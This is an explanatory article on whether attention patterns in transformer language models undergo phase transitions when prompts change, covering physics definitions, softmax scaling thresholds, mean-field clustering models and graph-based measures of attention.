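# Do transformer attention patterns show phase transitions under prompting?

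## What would it mean for attention to undergo a phase transition?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text. Their characteristic operation, attention, moves information between the words of a text. For each text, a transformer produces a large set of tables, called attention patterns, that record how much each word draws on each earlier word. Several researchers have claimed that these patterns can switch abruptly from one arrangement to another when a user changes the prompt, the text the model receives. They call this a phase transition, the physics term for events such as the freezing of water. Training has already fixed the model's weights, so only the prompt changes.

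Whether attention undergoes a phase transition depends on how strictly the term is defined. No finite network can undergo one in the strict physical sense, but almost any network does in the loosest sense whenever its input changes enough.

### How attention works

A transformer first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to each vector, so a token's vector at a given layer, called its *hidden state*, is its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Each layer contains a small network that transforms each token's hidden state separately, and an attention module, which is the only place where information passes from one token to another. The attention module consists of several *attention heads*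 that work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that one can treat the heads of a layer as independent units, each of which adds its own output to the hidden states.

A head multiplies every hidden state by three matrices of learned weights and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another yield a score, which is their dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry, then add up) divided by the square root of their length. In models that write text from left to right, a causal mask then deletes every score that would connect a token to a later one. A function named softmax converts the remaining scores of each token into positive weights that sum to one, by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Barez, Wu and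 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the whole table for one head as

A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens, d is the length of each query, and softmax acts on each row separately. Row *t* of the table A is the set of weights with which token *t* draws on the tokens up to and including itself.

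For example, suppose the prompt is "Snow melts in spring", with one token per word, and a head's queries and keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2. Suppose also that the query of "spring" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the keys are as follows (all the numbers are invented).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
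| melts | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| in | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| spring | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

The exponentials add up to 13.83, and each weight is an exponential divided by that total. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions, 53% from "Snow", 20% from "melts" and so on. It then multiplies the mixture by one more matrix and adds the result to the hidden state of "spring". The row for "in" has only three weights, because the mask hides "spring" from it, and the row for "Snow" has a single weight of 1. The four rows together are the *attention pattern* of this head for this prompt. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such patterns every time it reads a prompt, so any claim about a model's attention as a whole must summarise them.

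### Phases, transitions and crossovers

Physics has an older and more exact vocabulary for phase transitions. A *phase* is a condition of a large system, such as liquid or vapour, whose overall properties stay much the same over a range of circumstances. The *control parameter* is the quantity an experimenter varies, such as temperature. The *order parameter* is a measured quantity whose value distinguishes one phase from the other. For boiling water, this can be density, which drops by a factor of more than a thousand at 100 °C and ordinary pressure. Physicists call a transition *first-order* if the order parameter jumps.

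Iron, by contrast, loses its magnetisation without any jump. As it heats up, its magnetisation shrinks continuously, reaches zero at about 770 °C, and stays at zero with further heating. The curve still has a singular point, where an infinitely steep slope meets a flat line. This is a *second-order* transition. Water above about 220 atmospheres has no boiling point. As it heats up, it changes smoothly, though perhaps quickly, from a dense, liquid-like fluid to a thin, steam-like one. This is a *crossover*, and it can look identical to a transition when temperature is measured coarsely.

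What separates them is the behaviour of very large systems, and a little mathematics shows why. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, set out the standard picture. Suppose that a system takes the value *m* of its order parameter with a probability proportional to exp(−Λs(m)), where s(m) is a kind of cost and Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. When Λ is large, nearly all the probability gathers at the lowest point of s. If

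s(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive,

then for positive r the lowest point lies at m = 0. For negative r there are two lowest points, at plus and minus √(−r/u), and they move away from zero continuously as r falls. This is the magnet, with r standing in for the temperature. In the case of boiling water s has two separate valleys, and the temperature alters their relative depth. At the moment when the second valley becomes the deeper one, the lowest point leaps across.

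In a system of finite size, however, the leap is smoothed out. If the second valley is deeper than the first by Δ, and the valleys are equally wide, the probability of finding the system in the second is 1/(1 + exp(−ΛΔ)), a smooth S-shaped curve. For the probability to climb from 10% to 90%, Δ must change by about 4.4/Λ, which is 0.44 if Λ is 10 and 0.0044 if Λ is 1,000. The curve steepens in proportion to Λ and becomes a true step only when Λ is infinite. This is why Lavie and colleagues state that a phase transition, strictly speaking, exists only in a large-system limit. The smoothing is negligible in a glass of water, which contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, but it can matter in a prompt of a few thousand tokens.

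### Smooth networks and discrete prompts

With its weights fixed, a transformer is a chain of matrix multiplications, softmaxes and similar operations, nearly all of which are smooth. A small enough change in the input vectors therefore produces a small change in every attention weight. In the example above, if the score of "Snow" rises from 2 while the other scores stay fixed, its weight climbs from 0.53 to 0.76 at a score of 3 and to 0.89 at a score of 4. The slope of a softmax weight *w* with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which never exceeds one quarter. Many layers can compound modest slopes into a very steep one, so a slight change in input may change the network's response sharply, but the response still varies continuously.

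There are exceptions, but they are not very interesting. Some networks contain functions with corners, where the slope of the response can change abruptly but the response itself stays continuous. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 send each token only to the few sub-networks that a router ranks highest, so the output can jump when two sub-networks swap ranks. But that jump comes from a switch that engineers built in at a known place, not from the collective reorganisation that the comparison with freezing suggests.

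Prompts raise the opposite difficulty. They are made of whole tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between one that contains the word "true" and one that contains "false", so any change in attention between them is trivially a jump. An experimenter can restore the continuum by blending the two input vectors in varying proportions, but the network is smooth along that path (routers aside), so attention cannot jump there. At finite size, then, the strict question of whether attention changes discontinuously has no interesting answer.

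The way out is to take a limit, as physics does. Suppose the control parameter is the share of a prompt's examples that follow some rule. With ten examples the share can take only eleven values, but with a million it is nearly continuous, and one can ask whether the order parameter, as a function of that share, approaches a curve with a break in it. For a trained model with fixed weights, context length is the natural size to increase, and theorists of long-context attention also take this limit. One could instead make the model deeper or wider, but each new size would be a different network with its own training history, so the trend across sizes would mix the effects of size and training.

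### Change across layers and change during training

Two other kinds of change, across layers and during training, are easily mistaken for change under prompting. The first happens within a single reading of one prompt, as the hidden states move from layer to layer. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a document's hidden states by two numbers: how far their average lies from that of other documents, relative to their spread, and how many independent directions the spread occupies. In all eight trained models they measured, the path traced by these numbers across layers entered the same central region of the diagram, typically about a tenth of the way through the network, and stayed there. In randomly initialised networks, most paths drifted outwards. But depth here acts like time, not like a temperature that an experimenter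 can raise or lower, and the measurements are of hidden states, not attention patterns. Song and colleagues do speak of a phase transition during training, with the training step as the control parameter. In one model, Pythia-1.4B, the share of deep-layer states inside the central region jumped from almost nothing to a large majority between steps 256 and 512. The Pythia developers saved no version between those two steps, so it is unknown how sudden the jump was.

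Most of the older evidence for abrupt change in attention comes from training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that every model with more than one layer acquired *induction heads* early on. These heads complete repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. The heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In that window, the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss showed a small bump. Olsson and colleagues called this a "phase change". *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes,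 with ten random initialisations each. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared between one saved version and the next, at a step that varied with the initialisation, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Around that point, certain heads changed from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns, such as attending to the previous token. Copying the later patterns into the earlier version of the model transferred most of the ability. None of this shows a singularity, and Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads improved gradually and only their sum rose sharply.

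The theory of Lavie and colleagues does meet the strict definition, for a much simpler network. The network has one layer, one head and no causal mask, and it must output the previous token at each position. The control parameter is the number of training sequences, and the order parameters measure how closely the attention pattern resembles each of two patterns, uniform averaging and perfect copying of the previous token. With softmax, the calculation gives two competing minima, and near 300 training sequences the lowest one jumps from almost uniform attention to copying, which is a first-order transition. Networks trained by ordinary methods followed the predicted curve closely. With *linear attention*, a variant that omits the softmax, a second-order transition to uniform averaging comes first, and copying then takes over through a crossover, which is a fast change but not a true transition.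 Every point on these curves is a separately trained network, so the theory describes which pattern a network learns from its data, not whether a trained network would switch patterns if its prompt changed.

The term itself adds to the confusion, because many people who study the internals of neural networks use "phase transition" for any abrupt change. Barez and colleagues, for example, explicitly apply it to qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous. In an online discussion of training, the mathematician Daniel Murfet distinguished two of the meanings. In one, the statistically favoured solution changes as the amount of data grows, which physicists would call a first-order transition. In the other, a training run lingers near one configuration and then moves to another, which belongs to the theory of dynamical systems. He thinks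 the link between the two is not obvious. Loose usage is harmless if everyone remembers that it is loose, but it becomes a problem when an author observes a fast change and then draws conclusions, about critical points or universal laws, that follow only from the strict definition.

### Three strengths of claim

The assertion that attention undergoes a phase transition under prompting can thus stand for at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

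The weakest claim, the regime claim, is that prompts of different kinds put attention into different *regimes*, ranges of conditions under which the measurements look alike. Supporting it requires two kinds of prompts and a summary of the attention patterns that differs more between the kinds than within each. The prompts should preferably come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the feature under test, since otherwise a difference in length or vocabulary could explain the result. Even then, the claim is easy to support. Given "A B C A", an induction head puts the last token's attention on B. If that last token is replaced with D, which has not occurred before, the head has nothing to match, so the attention goes elsewhere, often to an attention sink (a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention whatever its content). Changing one token redirects the entire row, though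 the head is working as it ordinarily does. Two regimes also need not have a sharp boundary between them, just as cold honey and warm honey flow very differently but the change between them is gradual.

A stronger claim is that a gradual change in the prompt produces a steep change in attention. This requires a control parameter with many ordered settings, such as the number of examples or the proportion of them that follow a rule. Comparing two kinds of prompt is not enough, however different they are. The claim also requires a baseline, because softmax itself produces S-shaped curves, as the "Snow" example showed. An attention weight whose score increases steadily should therefore rise rapidly between two plateaus. The change needs a special explanation only if it is steeper than that or happens in many heads at the same point.

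The strongest claim, sharpening, is that the change becomes more abrupt as the system grows and tends towards a discontinuity or some other singularity. Only this claim justifies the physicists' term. Testing it means repeating the whole measurement at several sizes. Suppose that in a prompt with 100 examples, some order parameter completes most of its rise between the 20th example and the 40th. If with 1,000 examples the rise takes place between the 200th and the 400th, it still occupies a fifth of the range, and it is a crossover. If it takes place between the 290th and the 310th, it has narrowed to a fiftieth of the range, and a transition becomes a serious possibility. Narrowing can mislead, though, if the rise always happens between the 20th and the 40th example. It then shrinks as a fraction of the prompt, and the supposed critical point moves towards zero on that scale, only because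 the prompt has grown while the model still needs about thirty examples.

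## Can softmax attention switch abruptly in theory?

Softmax attention can switch abruptly if the attention scores are multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the prompt. Theorists have derived several thresholds at which attention stops spreading over the whole prompt and concentrates on one or a few tokens. In the simplest case, this change meets the strict definition of a phase transition. But theorists vary the factor, which users can't set, and the results are rather different when it stays fixed and only the prompt changes.

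### A threshold in the simplest case

The total that softmax divides by grows with the prompt, so a token whose score exceeds the others by a fixed amount receives less weight in longer prompts. Engineers often compensate by multiplying all the scores by a factor β that grows with the number of tokens n, for example in proportion to log n (here always the natural logarithm). In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked how fast β should grow. They studied a drastically simplified attention head with no causal mask. The query, key and value are all the token's own vector, rescaled to length one, so the score between two tokens measures how similar they are. A token scores 1 with itself and, in the simplest case, the same number ρ, between 0 and 1, with every other token.

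Now let β = γ log n, where γ is a constant. Because e raised to the power γ log n equals n^γ, every exponential in the softmax becomes a power of n. The token itself contributes n^γ to the total. Each of the n − 1 others contributes n^(γρ), so together they contribute nearly n^(1+γρ). The share of attention that goes to other tokens is therefore

share = (n − 1)n^(γρ) / (n^γ + (n − 1)n^(γρ)).

For large n, the term with the larger exponent dominates. The exponents are equal when γ = 1 + γρ, or γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below this threshold, the other tokens together outweigh the token's own term because there are so many of them, and attention is nearly uniform because they all have the same score. Above it, the token's own term dominates and the token attends mostly to itself. If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2, and the share of attention going to other tokens is as follows.

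| Context length n | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

With 1,000 tokens and γ = 1, the token still gives itself about 32 times as much weight as it gives any other token, but that is only 3% of the total.

The change gets sharper as n grows, as the strict definition requires. For all but the shortest prompts, the share is very nearly 1/(1 + exp(log n · (γ(1 − ρ) − 1))), which is the S-shaped curve of the two-valley system with log n in place of the size Λ. To bring the share down from 90% to 10%, γ must rise by about 4.4/((1 − ρ) log n). For ρ = 0.5, that is 3.8 with ten tokens, 1.3 with a thousand and 0.64 with a million. The change becomes a true step in the limit of infinite n, but attention approaches that limit very slowly, because halving the width of the change requires squaring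 the prompt length.

The head's outputs also jump. Below the threshold, every token receives nearly the same average of all the vectors, so the similarity between any two outputs tends to 1, which is called *rank collapse*. Above the threshold, each token gets its own vector back, and the similarity stays at ρ. Exactly at the threshold, it tends to 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ), or 0.8 when ρ is 0.5. A real transformer adds the head's output to the hidden state, which makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. If the output and the old state have equal weight and ρ is again 0.5, the similarity tends to 0.8 below the threshold, 0.64 at it and 0.5 above it.

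The assumption of equal similarities is unrealistic, and Chen and colleagues relaxed it. For similarities anywhere between ρ₁ and ρ₂, they proved that tokens draw together when γ is below 1/(1 − ρ₁) and that each token attends only to itself when γ is above 1/(1 − ρ₂). There may be an intermediate phase between the two bounds, and they proved that one exists if each token is very similar to a small group of tokens (whose size grows more slowly than n) and less similar to a large group. Attention then goes mainly to the small group, which is presumably what a useful head should do. In their simulations with random vectors, the change was sharp in high dimensions, where all the similarities are close to one value, and smoother in low dimensions, where they vary more. A sharp change thus depends on the other tokens all being equally similar to the token that receives the attention.

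### Why the published thresholds disagree

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, found a different threshold, at which the scores need to grow only like the square root of log n. They studied untrained networks, whose query and key matrices contain random numbers, so the scores are random too. A row of attention then resembles the *random energy model*, a standard model in statistical physics in which each state of a system has an energy drawn at random from a bell curve.

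A rough argument shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the n scores are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β multiplies them. About n·exp(−a²/2) tokens have a score near a, and each contributes exp(βa) to the softmax total. The product of the two is largest at a = β. But the highest of n such scores is only about √(2 log n), which is 3.7 for a thousand tokens. If β is smaller than this, most of the total comes from many tokens with scores near β, and no single token contributes much. If β is larger, no tokens have scores near β, and the few highest scores supply most of the total. The threshold is therefore √(2 log n).

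In a real untrained network, the scores in a row are also correlated because the tokens resemble one another. If their typical similarity is ρ, part of the randomness is shared by the whole row. Adding the same number to every score leaves softmax unchanged, so only the remaining randomness affects the attention weights. Its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the full scores, which raises the threshold to √(2/(1 − ρ)) times √(log n). Giorlandino and Goldt obtained this value with a fuller calculation that includes the correlations between rows.

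Their transition is continuous (second-order), while the one in the equal-similarity model is a jump (first-order). Their order parameter is the sum of the squared attention weights in a row, averaged over the random matrices. It is near zero when attention is spread thinly and 1 when a single token has all of it. In the limit of infinite length, it is zero up to the threshold and then rises as 1 − β_c/β, where β is now the multiplier in units of √(log n) and β_c is its threshold value. The change is much more gradual in finite prompts. They estimate that at 90% of the threshold the order parameter is still about 0.27 with a thousand tokens and 0.07 with a million. In their measurements with 1,024 tokens, the change came at a lower multiplier than the theory predicts for infinite length. They were studying how to initialise a network so that it trains well, and the usual choices are far from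 the threshold. For BERT, an early transformer, they put β at about 0.016, compared with a threshold of about 1.41.

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the equal-similarity paper by several of the same authors, derives a third growth law. The setup has one fixed query and n keys placed at random on a sphere in d dimensions. A key that points in the same direction as the query has the maximum score of 1, and more keys score close to 1 as the prompt grows. Softmax with multiplier β gives comparable weight only to keys whose scores are within about 1/β of the best, which lie in a patch of radius about 1/√β around the query. The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so the patch contains about n·β^(−(d−1)/2) keys. This number is of order one when β is of order n^(2/(d−1)). If β grows more slowly, the weight of every key tends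 to zero. If it grows faster, the weight of the nearest key tends to one. At the critical rate, a handful of nearby keys share the attention in proportions that remain random even as the prompt grows.

The growth of the critical multiplier β with prompt length n depends strongly on the dimension d. When the prompt becomes a thousand times longer, β increases about 32-fold in five dimensions but only 1.24-fold in 65, which is roughly the length of a key in many models. (If the keys lie on a lower-dimensional surface that passes through the query, the dimension of that surface counts instead.) The change in attention is gradual, so by the strict definition it is a crossover. At the critical rate, β equals a constant times n^(2/(d−1)). As that constant increases, the typical weight of the nearest key rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1, along a curve that settles into a fixed shape as n grows.

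The three idealised heads have different growth laws and different kinds of change because each assumes a different arrangement of the competing scores below the best one. In the equal-similarity model, all n − 1 competitors sit at the same fixed distance below the winner, so the multiplier must grow like log n to outweigh them all. With bell-curve scores, the winner moves away from the bulk as n grows, and only a few competitors remain near it, separated by gaps of about 1/√(2 log n). A multiplier of order √(log n) is enough to tell them apart. On the sphere, the best scores cluster just below a maximum, which makes them harder to separate. Bruno and colleagues therefore regard the three laws as compatible descriptions of different geometries.

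*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem that covers any row of scores, random or not. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the highest score. The critical scale Λ is the largest value of log N(t)/t over all positive t. In the equal-similarity model, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = 1 − ρ, so Λ = log n/(1 − ρ), which is the threshold derived above. As prompts grow, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes if the ratio of the multiplier to Λ tends to zero, and one token takes all the attention if that ratio grows without limit. How sharply attention changes between these extremes depends on the scores, as the case of the sphere shows.

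The advantage of this approach is that one can measure Λ in a trained model. Hayase and Karakida did so for Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on contexts of up to 8,192 tokens, and for a small GPT model that they trained themselves with a learnable multiplier for every position. They fitted Λ to a power of log n. For Qwen, the exponent was about 2.3 in tests with 16,384 tokens and about 1.75 with 32,768. For the small model, it was between 0.5 and 0.7. So neither log n nor its square root is universal. Each Qwen fit rests on only four context lengths, and the exponent changed between the two tests, so it is doubtful that even a single model follows a single law. However, when Hayase and Karakida tried different multipliers on Qwen, the model predicted text best at exponents of 2.5 for 16,384 tokens and 2.0 for 32,768, close to the values they had fitted from the scores alone.

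*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested the bell-curve assumption directly, using the attention that 272 heads of an open-weight model gave to whole sentences. Independent bell-curve scores did not fit the data exactly, and how they failed changed with context length. This is unsurprising, since training is meant to make scores depend on content.

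### Clusters that merge across layers

All of these results concern a single layer. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys work that follows tokens through many layers. This work treats depth as time and each token as a particle on a sphere. At every moment, each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with softmax weights that depend on similarity and on a multiplier β. The approach is called *mean-field* because a token's motion depends on the others only through their overall distribution.

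In three or more dimensions, all the tokens eventually converge to the same point from almost any starting arrangement. If they start in several well-separated groups, each group first contracts to a tight cluster in a time of order β. The clusters then stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with β, until the closest pair merges, and later the next pair. A measure of the tokens' total similarity stays flat for long stretches and jumps at each merger.

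These jumps happen across layers, not under prompting, but the prompt affects when they happen because it sets the tokens' starting positions. For large β, the time the closest pair takes to merge is proportional to exp(β(1 − s)), where s is their initial similarity. With β = 10, a prompt that raises s from 0.6 to 0.7 shortens this time by a factor of about 2.7. Since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a modest change of wording could make a pair merge within the network when it otherwise would not have merged by the last layer, and attention in the final layers would then look quite different. This sensitivity to the prompt increases with β, not with prompt length.

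It is doubtful how far this applies to trained language models. The basic equations omit the causal mask and the feed-forward networks between attention layers. They also use the same simple interaction at every depth, while a real model has different learned matrices in each layer. Rigollet shows token vectors becoming more similar across the layers of one trained model, ALBERT. However, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that similarity rises steadily only with random weights, and changes little from layer to layer after training.

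### A head that locks or falls silent

In one recent model, the prompt sets the threshold. *Everything in its right place* (Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas, 2026) replaces softmax with a system of oscillators called a radio head. Each earlier token is an oscillator that carries a value vector, and its frequency falls as the token gets older. Another oscillator, the receiver, has a frequency that the network computes from the current token. An earlier token pulls on the receiver more strongly if its value matches the current token's query. The gain G is the strength of this pull, and the detuning Δ is the difference between the earlier token's frequency and the receiver's. A learned coupling K scales all the pulls.

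The receiver can settle in one of two ways. If K exceeds a critical value, it *locks*: it joins the rhythm of the tokens that pull on it, and the attention weights sum to one. Otherwise it stays *silent*, and the weights sum to K²/K_c², which is less than one. The critical value is

K_c = 1/√(sum over tokens of G²/Δ²).

Training fixes K, but K_c depends on the tokens present. If K is 1 and a prompt of irrelevant text gives a sum of 0.25 (the numbers are again invented), then K_c is 2 and the receiver is silent, with a total weight of 0.25. Adding one matching token with G = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5 contributes 3.24, which raises the sum to 3.49. K_c then falls to 0.54, below K, and the receiver locks. Near the threshold, the signal it picks up grows from zero as the square root of the distance from K_c, so the transition is continuous, like that of iron.

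Trained networks used both states. In one task, the network was given a list of pairs and had to recall the partner of a given item. Its receivers locked when the item was on the list and stayed silent otherwise. In another task, the network had to count the earlier copies of a token, and it worked far below the threshold, where each copy adds separately to the total weight. When Arola-Fernández and colleagues raised the coupling, the total grew in proportion to the number of copies until it reached one, after which the network could no longer count correctly. In a small language model trained on simple stories, most receivers locked and some stayed silent.

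The content of a prompt could therefore switch a head from one phase to another, even with a modest number of tokens. The singularity does not require a long prompt because the limit is in the width of the head and the time the receiver has to settle. The trained networks include a little noise to smooth the singularity, since training would otherwise encounter infinite slopes. But softmax attention cannot use this mechanism, because its weights always sum to one and a head can therefore never switch off completely. Arola-Fernández and colleagues tested only small networks and leave open whether the same phases would appear in large ones. Their model shows that some form of attention can have phases that a prompt selects, but it is not evidence that existing language models have them.

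### What a prompt can change

*TabICLv2* (2026) points out that standard attention does not adjust for the number of tokens. A few models do, such as Qwen-7B-Chat, which multiplies its attention scores by log n/log 8,192 once the prompt's length, n, exceeds the model's training length. Even then, the user can change the multiplier only by changing the prompt's length. A prompt can therefore affect a softmax head only through the number of tokens and the gaps between their scores.

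Take a head in which one token scores higher than all the others by a gap g, measured after all scaling, while the others are tied. Its weight is

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)),

and it has half the attention when g = log(n − 1). *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) derives the corresponding guarantee for the worst case: to keep a fixed share of attention on one token, the gap must grow like the logarithm of the context length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a small group of favoured tokens.

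If only the length of the prompt changes, attention shifts gradually from the favoured token to the rest. With a gap of g = 7, the token has 90% of the attention in a prompt of about 120 tokens, half at about 1,100 and 10% at about 9,900. Covering this range takes a prompt about 81 times longer whatever the gap, so a larger gap doesn't make the shift sharper. In a model with a causal mask, one long prompt can contain the whole shift, because later rows of the attention pattern cover more tokens. The prediction is similar if the scores follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is roughly e⁸, or 3,000 tokens, and longer prompts put the head in the diffuse phase.

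Suppose instead that the length stays the same and a change of wording raises the gap. To lift the favoured token from 10% to 90% of the attention, the gap must increase by 4.4, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million. The table above shows a sharper change for longer prompts because it measures the multiplier in units of log n, and in those units the change narrows as the threshold moves further away and the width stays the same. The step is real in the theory, but someone who edits a prompt and watches one head would see an S-shaped curve of the same width at every length. In a model like Qwen, the multiplier amplifies the gap beyond the training length, so the width does shrink, but only from 4.4 at 8,192 tokens to 3.8 at 32,768.

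The control parameter might also be the proportion of the prompt that is relevant. If a fraction x of the tokens score g higher than the rest, together they receive x·e^g/(x·e^g + 1 − x) of the attention. With g = 3, relevant tokens that make up 1% of the prompt get 17% of the attention, 5% get 51%, and 20% get 83%. The curve is steep at first, but it does not sharpen as the prompt gets longer, because the formula does not depend on the prompt length n. A single softmax head with fixed score gaps therefore cannot produce a phase transition in the proportion of relevant text. If an experiment found that the change did sharpen with length, the gaps would have to be changing, or several layers would have to be acting together.

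Gaps in trained models depend on what else the prompt contains. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measured them in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that retrieve information, comparing misleading passages that resemble the right one with plainly irrelevant passages. On average, a token from a misleading passage added about 340 times as much to the softmax total as a token from an irrelevant one. The ratio was nearly 3,000 when misleading passages were rare and only about 60 when they made up 90% of the distracting text. The first few misleading passages therefore cause most of the loss of attention to the right passage. An experimenter who went straight from 0% to 10% could easily mistake this early loss for a threshold, though the softmax formula doesn't contain one.

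The single-layer theories take the scores as given, which is their most serious omission. In a trained model, the scores in a deep layer depend on hidden states that all the earlier layers have altered, so a small edit to the prompt might shift a score gap by ten units or hardly at all. Hayase and Karakida list deriving the scores from the architecture, the data and the course of training as an open problem.

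## How is an attention pattern measured geometrically?

Researchers who compare attention under different prompts often treat each attention pattern as a graph, a network of connected tokens, and summarise it with a few numbers. Some measure how evenly each token's attention is spread, and others measure how tightly the tokens are connected. All of them also depend on factors other than the prompt's meaning, such as the prompt's length and how the graph is built. A difference in these numbers between two prompts is therefore informative only if those other factors are the same for both.

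### From a table of weights to a graph

The following pattern again uses the prompt "Snow melts in spring". Its last row was worked out earlier, and the other weights are invented.

| | Snow | melts | in | spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | | | |
| melts | 0.60 | 0.40 | | |
| in | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| spring | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In the *attention graph*, each token is a node, and each weight is an edge from the attending token to the token it attends to. Most researchers drop the diagonal weights, which are those each token gives to itself. That leaves six edges here.

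Many studies also average the heads of a layer first, to get one graph per layer. The average can be more spread out than the attention of any single head. For example, if one head puts all its attention on one token and a second head puts all its attention on another, the average is split evenly between the two tokens.

Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so unless weak edges are removed, all prompts of the same length produce the same graph with different weights. The usual remedy is to remove edges below a threshold weight. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) warned in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* that this makes the graph unstable, because moving the threshold changes the number of edges, loops and separate parts.

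Some measures need distances, which should be short where attention is strong. Taking the negative logarithm of each attention weight does this, turning a weight of 0.60 into a distance of 0.51 and a weight of 0.07 into 2.66. Adding these distances along a path corresponds to multiplying the weights, so the shortest path is the chain of edges with the largest product of weights.

The causal mask gives every edge a direction, from a later token to an earlier one. Some standard tools work only on undirected graphs, so *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026), a study of attention while models read mathematical proofs, averages the attention table A with its transpose, W = (A + Aᵀ)/2. The drawback is that an undirected path can run from "in" through "Snow" to "spring", although "Snow" cannot attend to either of them.

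### How widely attention is spread

The simplest measure needs no graph. The *row entropy* of token *t* is

H(t) = −Σ A(t,j) log A(t,j),

where the sum runs over the tokens *j* that it can see. For "spring" this is 1.17. Since e^1.17 is 3.2, the row is as spread out as an even split among 3.2 tokens. The average over the four rows is 0.72.

Row entropy rises with length because there are more tokens to attend to. Its maximum for token *t* is log *t*, so even a head that always spreads its attention evenly has an average row entropy of 1.51 with 10 tokens and 2.12 with 20. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) removes the weight on the diagonal and then divides each row's entropy by its maximum, which puts it between 0 and 1. This corrects for the changing maximum but not for the way softmax dilutes attention as the prompt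 grows. In the earlier example of a token that scores 7 higher than the rest, the normalised entropy of the last row rises from 0.16 to 0.60 as the prompt grows from 120 to 1,100 tokens. The safest control is to compare only prompts with the same number of tokens.

*Effective rank* applies the same idea to the whole table. Any matrix is a sum of simple one-directional matrices, whose strengths are its *singular values*. If p(i) is the share of the *i*-th singular value in their total, then

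effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i)).

In the example, the effective rank is 2.7 out of a possible 4. It is 1 if every token attends only to the first one, and it equals the number of tokens if every token attends only to itself. The mask makes the table triangular and every token gives itself some weight, so the ordinary rank always equals the number of tokens and would be useless here. The mask also raises the effective rank, for example from 1 to 1.8 for two tokens with even attention.

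Longer prompts usually leave room for more directions. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the same exponential of an entropy to count the patterns of variation that hidden states occupy on an attention graph. They gave a language model number sequences and increased the context from 100 to 2,000 tokens. The count rose for every kind of sequence, but faster for chaotic sequences than for repetitive ones. Finding an effect of content therefore requires comparing counts at the same context length.

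### Density, paths and connectivity

*Graph density* is the number of edges divided by the number the mask allows, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n tokens, leaving out the diagonal. With a threshold of 0.1, the example keeps five of its six edges, so its density is 0.83.

A fixed threshold can produce a jump by itself. Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly and the threshold is 0.01. Token 100 gives each visible token exactly 0.01, so all of its edges are kept. Token 101 gives each slightly less, so all of its edges are removed. Lengthening the prompt from 100 to 101 tokens would therefore leave the last token with no edges, even though the head still spreads its attention evenly. Concentrated attention avoids this sudden loss, but density still falls as the prompt grows, because a row that sums to one can have at most 100 weights of 0.01 or more. One solution is to lower the threshold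 as the number of visible tokens grows. Bao and colleagues drew only edges above 2.5/n in their graphs, but calculated their measures from all the weights.

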